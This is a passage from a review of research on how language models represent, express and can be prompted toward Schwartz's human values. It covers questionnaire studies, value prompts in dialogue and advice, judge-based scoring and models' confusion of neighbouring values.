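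They suggest the pattern might come from either the original training on text or later stages such as instruction tuning. Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training could show which. Abootorabi and colleagues found a weak circle in models' activations using questions outside the PVQ-RR, so memorisation of its items is a less likely explanation, but the models could have learned the theory itself.

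A user who wants advice that suits a cautious person doesn't care whether the model learned about caution from novels or from Schwartz, but the source matters a great deal to a psychologist. Rozen and colleagues propose using anchored models to test hypotheses and refine questionnaires, and a model that has learned Schwartz's theory cannot provide independent support for it. A fairer test would use new portraits, written after the model's training ended and based on behaviour that the literature doesn't discuss.

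### Do models answer the question or pick a label?

A model's survey answers can also reflect how a question is laid out. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey on topics such as work, income and health insurance. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of Americans who chose it.

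All the models favoured whichever answer had the label "A". GPT-2 could appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on the order of the answers to a question about sex. To cancel out this bias, the researchers then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or a large sample of them. The answers from models without instruction tuning became almost evenly spread over the options, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions, but tuning tended to bring answers closer to the census data only in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

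A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever human group has the most evenly divided opinions, but the similarity is misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect explains, without reference to the training data, which groups models seemed to represent in earlier studies.

The finding is a good reason to distrust a model's answer to a single question, but it doesn't explain the value circle. A constant preference for the number 5 raises every value equally and leaves the correlations unchanged. Random answers would produce a random map, with a misfit of about 0.9 instead of 0.11. A bias could imitate the wave only if it depended on both the anchor and the content of each item, and such a bias would be hard to distinguish from understanding the question.

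Biases that vary between runs could still distort the maps, for example if a model rates everything high in one run and low in the next. Centring the scores would remove this effect. Rozen and colleagues describe centring them for their rankings, but don't say whether they also did so before calculating the correlations.

The main experiment presented all 57 items at once, while a repeat with the two Llama models asked the questions one at a time. With value anchors, the misfit in the repeat was 0.18 for the smaller model, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 before, and 0.14 for the larger, compared with 0.10. The names prompt was much less stable, and its misfit for the larger model at temperature 0.7 rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The result for anchors therefore doesn't depend on the model seeing the whole questionnaire, but results for weaker prompts can depend heavily on the format.

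### Newer models without a value prompt

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) reaches a much less favourable result with more recent models, but it doesn't use value prompts. It uses a Q-sort, in which people sort statements into columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column holds a fixed number of statements, so nobody can rate everything as important. The researchers wrote 140 moral statements covering Schwartz's 19 values, and 35 people sorted them into nine columns.

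Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families each ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures. A program converted the resulting 240 rankings into the nine columns. The researchers then built one map of the statements from the people's sorts and one for each combination of model and temperature. The maps have three dimensions because the people's sorts fell into three typical outlooks.

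The two maps hardly matched. After Procrustes rotation, the highest correlation between their coordinates was 0.372, for GPT-5.1. For the distances between statements, the highest correlation was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the human map comes from differences between 35 people, while a model's map comes from differences between ten reruns of the same prompt. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no map. The reruns of Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0 correlated at 0.997, so its map magnified tiny differences. At that temperature, the three models with the least consistent reruns had the three best matches. The low scores arise for much the same reason that the basic prompt failed in Rozen and colleagues' experiment, which is that repeated answers from one respondent don't show how people in a population differ.

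Zheng and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoids this problem, correlating each model's average ranking across reruns with the three human outlooks. The highest of the three correlations had a median of only 0.143 across models and temperatures, and never exceeded 0.332. The questionnaire correlations were much higher, at about 0.8, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Ordering 140 single statements is much harder than ordering 19 averages, and an outlook shared by part of a small sample is a narrower target than the average of 49 cultural groups.

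The task may also be too unstable to reveal a model's priorities. After the prompt for GPT-5.1 was reworded, the model's new average ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at temperature 0.7. Low agreement with people is hard to interpret when a model's own rankings agree so little across prompt wordings. Giving the models value anchors before the sort would create differences between respondents and make the study comparable with the questionnaire results.

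### Do models need a value system of their own?

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue against the assumption, shared by all these comparisons, that a theory of human values is the right framework for a model. They took an approach from psychology that looks for traits or values in the words people use, and applied it to text written by models.

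A program collected the values that appear in a large set of models' replies and removed near-duplicates. The researchers then combined 33 models with 21 prompts, which gave them 693 simulated subjects, and scored each subject's replies for every value by generative psychometrics. Finally, they looked for groups of values that rise and fall together, and found five:

| Factor | Examples of the values in it |
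| --- | --- |
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure |
| Rule-following | Order, responsibility, prudence |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, achievement |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic |

Ye and colleagues compared this system with Schwartz's in three ways. First, they measured how well each grouping accounts for the correlations between the specific values, using the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four higher-order groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. Second, they used the values in models' replies to predict which of two models is safer. Predictions were correct in 87% of cases with the five factors, 81% with the four groups and 74% with the ten values. Third, they trained a model towards target values, and their system gave slightly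 better scores for helpfulness and harmlessness than Schwartz's.

The new system's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Researchers usually want a comparative fit index of at least 0.90, so none of the systems fits well, and on another common measure of fit Schwartz's systems did slightly better (0.10 and 0.11, against 0.12 for the five factors, where lower is better). The margins of error for predicting safety were 9 to 16 percentage points, so the ranges overlap. The test of fit also favoured the new system, because Ye and colleagues built that system from half of their measurements and tested it on the other half. They assigned the same specific values to Schwartz's categories using a program's estimate of how similar their meanings were.

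The five factors are also closer to Schwartz's theory than the argument implies. They form a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, much as the theory places stimulation opposite conformity. The study's design may have contributed to this, because the 21 prompts are value anchors in the style of Rozen and colleagues, who based theirs on Schwartz's values. Some of the differences between the 693 subjects must therefore come from a theory of human values.

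Rationality is the factor with no obvious counterpart among Schwartz's ten values. Companies train chatbots to be objective and neutral, so it makes sense that models differ in how strongly they express these traits, and a questionnaire designed for people would not detect that difference. Researchers would need to repeat the analysis on replies to ordinary requests, without anchors, to find out whether models have a structure of their own.

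## Do prompted values show in conversation and advice, and can their strength be set?

People usually want a chatbot to reply to something they have said, and seldom ask it to elaborate on a value or fill in a questionnaire. A reply gives the model less opportunity to express a value the user hasn't raised. If a user writes "My friend has just lost her job" and the value prompt names achievement, the model has to bring in success and still answer the message.

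Three recent studies test value prompts in replies, and automatic scores in all three show that the prompts work, though much better for some values than others. Only one study asked human readers to compare replies written with and without a value prompt, and they saw only a small difference.

### Values gained and lost in a dialogue

Abbo and Belpaeme took 1,000 short everyday dialogues and had a model continue each one in line with each of Schwartz's ten values. Their baseline prompt was just "Generate a short response", and the value prompt added an instruction to align the response with a named value. A value detector classified each response as supporting the value, opposing it or neutral, and they counted the value as present only if the response was classified as supporting it.

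A dialogue may already express security before the model adds anything. Abbo and Belpaeme therefore ran the detector on the last two turns of the original dialogue, and again on the last turn plus the model's reply. A value could be gained, retained, lost or absent both times, and they combined the counts into a score:

score = gained + retained − lost − 0.5 × absent

The penalty for absence is smaller because some values don't suit some conversations. They then rescaled the score so that 0 is the worst possible result for that value and 1 is the best:

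rescaled score = (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

The table shows the counts for self-direction, which the detector found in 310 of the original dialogues.

| Outcome | Baseline prompt | Value prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gained | 175 | 550 |
| Retained | 192 | 292 |
| Lost | 118 | 18 |
| Absent both times | 515 | 140 |
| Score | −8.5 | 754 |
| Rescaled score | 0.39 | 0.85 |

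With the baseline prompt, the score is 175 + 192 − 118 − 257.5, or −8.5. The lowest possible score is −655, which the model would get if it lost the value in all 310 dialogues and never added it to the other 690. The highest is 1,000. The rescaled score is therefore (−8.5 + 655) ÷ (1,000 + 655), or 0.39.

With these weights, the rescaled score is close to the share of replies in which the detector found the value. For self-direction, this share rose from 37% to 84%. Averaged over the ten values, it rose from 55% to 82%, and the overall rescaled score rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

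Every value improved, with self-direction gaining the most (0.46) and conformity the least (0.10, from 0.44 to 0.54). Universalism gained only 0.12, but it started at 0.81 and had little room to rise. Conformity had plenty of room, and Abbo and Belpaeme suggest that it gained little because it is too abstract or too dependent on social context to express in a short reply.

The detector is a weak point, with an F1 score of 0.66 on labelled test sentences. For self-direction, it chose the right one of three labels only 52% of the time. But random errors would make the effect of a prompt look smaller. If a detector found 70% of the replies that express a value and wrongly reported it in 30% of the rest, a true rise from 40% to 80% of replies would look like a rise from 46% to 62%. Random errors therefore can't explain a rise of 47 percentage points for self-direction.

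Errors that depend on the prompt are more worrying. The detector may show a gain just because the reply repeats the value's name from the prompt, and the study has no control for this. Opposition to a value also counts the same as neutrality, so a prompt that turned neutral replies into opposing ones would not lower the score.

All the replies came from one older model with 13 billion parameters, Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored. Abbo and Belpaeme chose a version without safety training so that refusals wouldn't interfere, but the lack of that training may have made the model easier to steer than an ordinary chatbot.

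Newer models do respond to similar prompts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. The model answered as a security official, as a civil-rights activist or without a role, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each reply expressed a given value. In 93 of the 100 model-value pairs, the rating was highest when the role favoured the value, lower with no role and lowest when the role opposed it.

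This is strong evidence that current models can change sides on request. But a role such as "security official" largely supplies the position to argue for, while a model given only a value has to work out what it implies for the user's problem. The correct order of three ratings also doesn't show how far apart they are.

### Why strength is hard to rate

Advice has to match how strongly the user holds a value. Someone who cares only a little about security may want a reminder to keep some savings, not a warning against every risk. According to *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, explicit instructions to express a value can make a model exaggerate it and reply less naturally.

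Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested whether a prompt can set the strength of a value. They first needed a way to measure strength, so they had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it). For 48% of texts, some models gave a positive rating and others a negative one.

Models agree better when they compare texts. A judge that has to choose a number must decide what counts as a 4 or a 7, and models draw those lines in different places. A judge that only has to say which of two texts supports security more does not need a scale. Kim and colleagues therefore score a reply by its position among reference texts:

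1. For each value, models compare thousands of texts in pairs, and a program turns the results into a strength for every text. These become the reference texts.
2. To score a new reply, the program picks five reference texts from different parts of the scale.
3. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, puts the reply and the five references in order, from most supportive to most opposed.
4. After three rounds with different references, the program finds the strength that makes the three orders most probable.

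The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which calculates the probability of a ranking by picking one text at a time, starting with first place. Each text has a weight of *e* raised to the power of its strength, and its chance of being picked is its share of the total weight of the texts that remain. Suppose three texts have strengths of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The strongest text comes first with probability 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 0.67. The middle text then beats the weakest with probability 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or about 0.73. The probability of ranking all three from strongest to weakest is therefore 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. When the program scores a reply, it keeps the references' strengths fixed and adjusts only the reply's strength.

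The table compares the two methods on the Schwartz values. The last two rows use human labels from an existing dataset.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts on which models disagree about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels about the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
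| Agreement with human labels about which text is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking is better on every measure, but models still disagree about the sign of nearly three texts in ten. Many of these texts are probably close to neutral, where a small difference can change the sign. The scores are also relative to each value, so a 6 for power doesn't represent the same strength as a 6 for benevolence.

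In another check with 25 human evaluators, the ranking-based scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings from four models differed by 2.1 to 4.2. When people chose the stronger of two texts, their choice matched the scores 85.3% of the time. These checks support the measure, but they don't show whether readers would notice the effect of a value prompt, because the evaluators didn't compare prompted replies with unprompted ones.

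### Turning a value up and down

Kim and colleagues then gave ten models 500 questions, such as whether to donate to a charity or keep the money for a luxury. They adapted the value anchors of Rozen and colleagues to four levels, asking the model to answer in at most 100 words as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. A prompt's effect is the score of the model's reply minus the score of its reply without a value prompt. The study covers 32 values, duties and rights, 12 of them from Schwartz's theory.

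The models differed widely in how much prompting changed their replies. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when told to reject a value. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 were in the middle. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted the most in both directions and wrote clearly negative replies even about universalism and benevolence. Gemma 3 was also the judge, so its own result deserves some caution.

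Some values also responded to prompting more than others. Hedonism rose reliably when the prompt endorsed it but was hard to lower with prompts to reject it. Security mostly moved down, because the models' ordinary replies already supported it so strongly that it had little room to rise. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Abbo and Belpaeme also found the smallest gain for conformity, using a different detector and model, so the result probably isn't specific to one measure.

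How the prompt describes a value can matter as much as the value itself. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues compared prompts that describe a broad value with prompts that describe the narrower values within it. The table shows the average strength of the replies.

| Value and direction | Broad value in the prompt | Narrower values in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject benevolence | −3.3 | −3.7 |
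| Endorse benevolence | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Reject conformity | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Endorse conformity | 7.1 | 7.5 |

When told to reject conformity, the models still wrote replies that supported it, averaging 4.7. When told to reject its two parts, following rules and avoiding upsetting people, they wrote mildly opposed replies. The failure to reject conformity therefore comes at least partly from the wording. Rejecting conformity in general may have been too vague for the models to act on, while breaking a rule or offending someone is more concrete.

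For benevolence, the endorsement is about twice as far from zero as the rejection. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strength can't always be controlled exactly, especially for rejection. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that some values are harder to redirect than others when a prompt frames them negatively.

Refusals explain part of this asymmetry. Models refused most often when told to strongly reject a value, and fairly rarely when told to endorse one. Claude 4 Sonnet and gpt-oss refused more than most, and Grok 4 was among the models that refused least. But Phi-4 seldom refused when told to reject universalism or benevolence and was still very hard to steer on both, so refusals can't be the only reason.

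The sample replies show that models can fail to reject a value in several ways. Kim and colleagues told the models to strongly reject the well-being of people close to them, then asked about the charity and the luxury. Claude refused, writing that playing the part could normalise harmful attitudes. Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. Qwen3 gave it to charity because, it wrote, this would hurt the people close to it. Gemini kept the money and wrote a selfish speech. A low score could therefore come from a refusal, a compromise or an odd interpretation of the instruction, and a user would experience these very differently.

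The question is also an imperfect test because the charity would help strangers, while the prompt was about close relationships. Someone who doesn't care about their family could still donate.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the description of a value with three short texts that a user had supposedly written or agreed with, so the model had to infer the user's values. This reduced the largest shifts and slightly increased some of the smallest, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. Inferring values from texts is closer to how a chatbot might learn about a user in practice, but it seems to give weaker control than a direct instruction.

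The effect of an instruction at the start of a long conversation also fades. The researchers told Gemma 3 and Qwen3 to value or reject benevolence, then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. They ran 50 such conversations for each setting. As the conversations went on, the replies drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster after an instruction to reject benevolence. A chatbot that has to keep a value throughout a conversation may therefore need regular reminders.

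### Several values at once

People hold many values, so a useful prompt may have to combine them. Kim and colleagues tested prompts that paired two values at different strengths. When the values were similar, their effects roughly added up, and a prompt that endorsed one strongly and the other slightly shifted the replies in about that proportion. When the values were opposed, the replies tended to reflect one at the expense of the other.

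When models were asked to reject two opposed values, conformity and hedonism, often one fell sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose. Schwartz's theory suggests that rejecting both is difficult, since turning away from one value tends to mean turning towards its opposite.

Some prompts combined five values, endorsing one strongly and two slightly, and rejecting one slightly and one strongly. The strongly endorsed value largely determined the result. Rejecting a value mostly weakened it without reversing it. When a prompt strongly endorsed universalism and strongly rejected benevolence, which is next to universalism on the value circle, benevolence usually ended up near neutral. When a prompt strongly endorsed universalism and slightly endorsed conformity, conformity could even fall.

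A user therefore can't set the strength of each value in a detailed list independently. If they care a great deal about one value, a little about three others and not at all about a fifth, the replies will mostly be about the first. This may be tolerable in a short reply, which can seldom address five values properly.

### Advice for particular people

These tests use artificial profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead used real profiles from a survey in which a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans completed the 57-item questionnaire. They chose 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values, that differ from one another as much as possible.

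They also had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, a person has won a six-month funded residency to document street vendors, but elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on this person's help. They used most of the dilemmas for training and tuning, and kept 132 for the main test. With 152 profiles, this produced 20,064 replies for each kind of personalised prompt.

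Their main method includes only the values that matter for the question in the prompt. A classifier gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the dilemma, which a program multiplies by the user's centred score for that value. For example, a user with invented scores of 1.2 for security, 0.6 for achievement and −0.8 for stimulation might ask whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. If the relevance is 1 for security, 0.5 for achievement and 1 for stimulation, the products are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.8. The prompt then instructs the model to prioritise security and achievement over stimulation. It also defines these values and instructs the model not to name them in its reply.

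The researchers compared this targeted prompt with three others. The base prompt contains nothing about the user. The demographic prompt gives the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity. The full-profile prompt sorts all 19 values into five bands, from strong to much lower priority. They also combined the targeted prompt with activation steering, which adds vectors that represent values to the model's activations, and with fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the model for each value.

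GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own priorities, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. The table shows the averages for three models, along with GPT-4o's ratings of how well the reasoning in Llama's replies supports the advice.

| Information or method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama's reasoning (1 to 5) |
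| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base prompt | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 4.00 |
| Demographic prompt | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 3.95 |
| Full-profile prompt | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 | 3.81 |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 0.478 | 0.543 | not tested | 3.16 |
| Targeted prompt and fine-tuning | 0.522 | 0.593 | not tested | 3.41 |

Demographic details made almost no difference, so a model that adapts its advice to someone's age and politics doesn't necessarily get closer to that person's values. Full profiles helped a good deal, and the targeted prompt helped more with all three models.

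Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage over full profiles to selecting values for each question and contrasting high priorities with low ones. Their results suggest that most of the advantage comes from the contrast. When they removed the list of values to play down from the targeted prompt, leaving only the two values to favour, the correlation for Llama fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of replies, almost the same as the full-profile score of 0.292.

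The measure also somewhat favours the targeted prompt, because the values in that prompt are selected using the same relevance labels that determine which values count towards the correlation. A model with the full profile is given no indication of which of the 19 values will be scored.

### Whose values are hardest to express?

The correlations were lowest for users who care most about power. The table shows the averages for Llama, grouped by the user's most important value.

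| User's top value | Base prompt | Full-profile prompt | Targeted prompt | Targeted prompt and fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power–dominance | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Power–resources | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Universalism–concern | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Universalism–nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values, which include power and achievement, are the hardest to steer towards, and they suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial tendencies are the reason. But users who value dominance gained more from the targeted prompt than users who value nature (0.27 against 0.23). The dominance group still ended up with less suitable advice because the model's ordinary replies suited them so badly. The suspected explanation fits achievement better, as that group's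 gain of 0.18 was the smallest.

Stronger instructions might not help much if the model resisted power values, but if it only starts further from them, the same instruction works about as well as it does for anyone else, and the user just needs more of it. For dominance, the targeted prompt had a much larger effect than the full profile, which had almost none.

### How the judge treats value names

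The targeted and full-profile prompts both name values and instruct the model not to repeat the names, but it sometimes repeats them. In the residency dilemma, Llama's reply to the full-profile prompt cited the user's "strong emphasis on achievement, self-direction, and power resources".

This is why Poole and Jahanbakhsh tell the judge to disregard value names. A reply that says "this supports benevolence", for example, gets no credit for benevolence unless it recommends caring for or helping particular people. This rule makes their scores more convincing than those of Abbo and Belpaeme, whose detector had no such instruction.

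Even with the rule, a model can still benefit from repeating the prompt, because it can reuse the wording of the definitions the prompt supplies. In the same dilemma, for example, the reply to the targeted prompt mentions the user's "strong desire for independence and freedom to create", which is close to a definition of self-direction.

### What human readers noticed

In their human check, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people each read ten replies, five written with the base prompt and five with the targeted prompt. For each reply, the readers rated from 1 to 6 how much it emphasized each of six values. The two targeted values were among them, and three of the six were irrelevant to the dilemma. The researchers instructed readers to ignore whether they agreed with the advice.

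| Values rated | Base prompt | Targeted prompt | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

The difference of 0.19 for the targeted values comes from unrounded averages. If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (*p* = .031). Only the targeted values rose, as intended, but the rise is small on a six-point scale.

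The gains look much larger in the judge's scores. For Llama, the targeted prompt nearly tripled the average correlation with users' priorities, from 0.131 to 0.372. A correlation and an average rating measure different things, so the difference in size doesn't show that most of this improvement comes from errors in the judge's scoring.

A small change in ratings can produce a large change in correlation. Suppose a user ranks achievement first, security second and caring third, and a reply is rated 4, 4 and 5 on those values. The rank correlation is −0.87. If a value prompt raises the achievement rating to 5 and leaves the others unchanged, the correlation becomes 0. If this happens in only one reply in five, the average achievement rating rises by 0.2 and the average correlation by 0.17. The readers' 0.19 and the judge's improvement could therefore reflect much the same effect.

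The base replies also had limited room to improve, because readers already gave the targeted values 4.44 out of 6 without any personalisation. Advice on a dilemma about achievement tends to discuss achievement, whichever option it recommends. Everyday dialogues often have nothing to do with the value in the prompt, so their scores have more room to rise. The human check also used only the targeted prompt, so readers might have noticed more with fine-tuning or activation steering.

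Comparing the readers' 0.19 with Abbo and Belpaeme's rise from 0.57 to 0.83 is even less informative, because the first is a difference in perceived emphasis and the second comes from a yes-or-no detector applied to a different model, prompt and kind of conversation. The two results don't show that detectors exaggerate the effects of value prompts, or that readers would see a large change in the text where the detector measured large gains.

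The most useful comparison would be between the judge's average ratings and the readers' for the same replies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected both but report only that the two correlate at 0.48. This correlation shows that the judge and the readers tend to rank replies and values similarly, but it would be the same if the judge's ratings rose by 1 point where the readers' rose by 0.19.

Related work provides some evidence of such a gap. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 1,101 human judgments of replies that a model had adapted to facts about a user. People rated these replies no better than generic ones, while model judges widely preferred them. The study was about the quality of replies and not the values in them, so the parallel is loose, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model judge alone.

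Personalisation also lowered human readers' ratings less than the judge's. In a second study, 52 people rated how well the reasoning in Llama's replies supported the advice. They gave the base prompt 4.10 out of 5 and the fine-tuned model with the targeted prompt 3.88. The judge, GPT-4o, gave the same replies 3.97 and 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge penalises advice that favours personal ambition, even though it was instructed not to.

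Ratings of emphasis may miss which choice a reply recommends, which is what matters most to someone who wants advice. In the residency dilemma, the user cares most about achievement, self-direction and wealth. Llama recommended staying at home for the sake of the neighbours and the family when given the demographic prompt, and taking the residency when given the targeted prompt. Both replies discuss ambition and obligation, so a reader might rate their emphasis similarly despite the opposite recommendations. Counting how often a value prompt reverses the recommendation would measure its effect on advice more directly.

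## Which values are blurred or added unasked, and is the model or the measure at fault?

In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, ChatGPT's text failed to match the prompted value in four cases. In two of them, benevolence–caring and interpersonal conformity, it matched universalism words instead. All three values concern how one treats other people, and the paper describes a mixing of socially oriented values.

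Fischer and colleagues mention several explanations without testing them against one another. Four causes are possible:

- The model may merge the values, for example by writing about society at large when the prompt is about family and friends.
- The dictionary may credit ordinary words to the wrong value.
- The theory's wording may be misleading, because an academic definition can prompt a different text from an everyday description of the same value.
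- The motives may really be close, so that any good text about one touches on the other.

### Universalism words in texts about other values

The published word counts help separate these causes, because portraits and definitions describe the same values in different words. The table shows universalism's share of the dictionary words in replies about the other nine values.

| Value in the prompt | Replies to portraits | Replies to definitions |
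| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | 4% | 16% |
| Stimulation | 4% | 4% |
| Hedonism | 10% | 8% |
| Achievement | 6% | 27% |
| Power | 8% | 17% |
| Security | 13% | 27% |
| Tradition | 18% | 15% |
| Conformity | 18% | 22% |
| Benevolence | 6% | 21% |

The prompt's wording is the most likely reason ChatGPT mixed universalism into its replies about benevolence. For benevolence–caring alone, universalism's share was 8% with portraits and 38% with the definition, although each definition produced only five replies. The same model wrote both sets of replies, and the same dictionary scored them. If ChatGPT couldn't keep the two values apart, the portraits should have shown it too, but portraits of benevolence led to fewer universalism words than portraits of hedonism did.

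The definitions of achievement and security suggest how this happens. Achievement is far from universalism on the value circle, but its definition refers to socially accepted standards. The definition of personal security is "Safety in one's immediate environment". The dictionary counts "social", "society" and "environment" towards universalism, and these were three of the four most frequent dictionary words in the replies to definitions. A reply that discusses a safe home environment therefore scores for universalism even if it never mentions justice, tolerance or nature. In these cases, both the wording of the definitions and the dictionary are at fault.

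Wording explains less about interpersonal conformity, where universalism's share was 19% with portraits and 21% with the definition. The dictionary is probably the main cause here, because it produces a similar pattern in text that people wrote. In their earlier study of life stories, Fischer and colleagues noted that universalism tended to merge with tradition, conformity and security when Ponizovskiy and colleagues mapped the values in human writing. The dictionary counts the word "society" towards universalism whether the sentence is about equal rights or obeying the law.

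### Can models tell neighbouring values apart when they read?

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models recognise values when reading, without using the dictionary. They gave the models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked which value each text expresses most clearly. For example, one text says that people have to study and gain knowledge by themselves, and the correct answer is self-direction. The models saw only the names of the values, without definitions, and gave their first, second and third choices.

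To establish the correct answers, the researchers had two models label a large pool of texts and kept those on which both agreed. They then selected 1,000 of these and had two people label each one independently. At least one person chose the same value as the models for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%.

The researchers tested 21 models and analysed the 20 that reliably gave usable answers. The models' first choice was correct in 68.3% of cases, and the correct value was among their three choices in 89.2%. The two human readers agreed with each other on only 62.4% of the texts, but an individual reader chose the reference answer 78.1% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare with the models' 68.3%. The readers had a guide with definitions and examples, which may explain part of the ten-point gap.

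In 50.9% of their errors, the models chose a value neighbouring the correct one. Chetvergov and colleagues estimated the rate expected by chance by shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors. They kept the number of errors for each correct value and the number of times the model wrongly gave each label, which accounts for a model overusing one label. Neighbours made up only 24.4% of the shuffled errors, so the models do confuse related values. When a model wrongly chose a neighbour, the correct value was its second or third choice 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors.

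The direction of the errors is more informative.

| Value in the text | Value chosen instead | Frequency | Frequency of the reverse error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The models mistook universalism for benevolence ten times as often as the reverse, so something besides the similarity of the two values must favour benevolence. If similarity were the only cause, the models should often make both mistakes, as they do with stimulation and hedonism.

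Ambiguous texts explain little of this, since the models also often fail on texts where people agree. On the 611 texts for which both readers confirmed the reference answer, the models' accuracy was 70.6%, only slightly higher than the 68.3% on the full set. All eight confusions that recurred across models in the full set remained, including every one-way error in the table.

The models also differ greatly in their errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mistook universalism for benevolence in 80% of the universalism texts. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate model, was right 85.9% of the time overall and made most of the recurring errors fairly rarely. Both models read the same texts and chose from the same value names, so the errors are avoidable despite the closeness of the motives and the wording, and much of the fault lies with the individual models. Error patterns were about as similar between models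 of the same family as between unrelated models.

Wording may still make the task harder than necessary. "Benevolence" is an ordinary word for kindness, while a reader can't tell from the word "universalism" that it covers fairness and the protection of nature. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that definitions or examples might change the pattern. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) shows that details of a definition can matter. Its researchers rewrote the definitions of Schwartz's values until a model judge agreed reasonably well with human readers (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The new definition of stimulation, for example, excludes learning or trying something new unless excitement is the goal.

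To find out what misleads the models, Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts on which at least half the models made the same error, out of six common ones. In 23 of them, the models mistook universalism for benevolence, typically by reducing concern for everyone to care between individuals. A demand for equal access can then be read as a story about charity. In 11 others, the models chose security instead of conformity, focusing on the safety a rule brings rather than the rule itself. In nine, they interpreted protective control as a wish to dominate.

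These errors run in the opposite direction to most of the blurring in ChatGPT's texts. If a model that reads universalism as benevolence also wrote that way, its texts about universalism should contain many benevolence words. In 2023, the name "universalism–concern" did produce such texts. But benevolence words made up only 9% of the dictionary words in replies to universalism portraits and 5% in replies to universalism definitions, about the same share as in replies on other subjects.

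So the two studies don't suggest that models generally merge benevolence and universalism. Word counts overstate universalism, while models choosing from a list of value names pick it too rarely. ChatGPT could still be partly at fault, because the studies used different models, languages and tasks, and a model might extend benevolence too far when writing yet interpret universalism too narrowly when reading. People would have to read the 2023 texts to check this.

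The reading errors also matter for any study that uses a model as a judge. Suppose a researcher has 100 texts about universalism and 100 about benevolence. At the error rates Chetvergov and colleagues found, the models would label about 50 of the 200 as universalism and 111 as benevolence. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the writer of these texts prefers kindness to justice. In earlier experiments, value prompts barely changed measured conformity, which could be partly because the judges read it as security.

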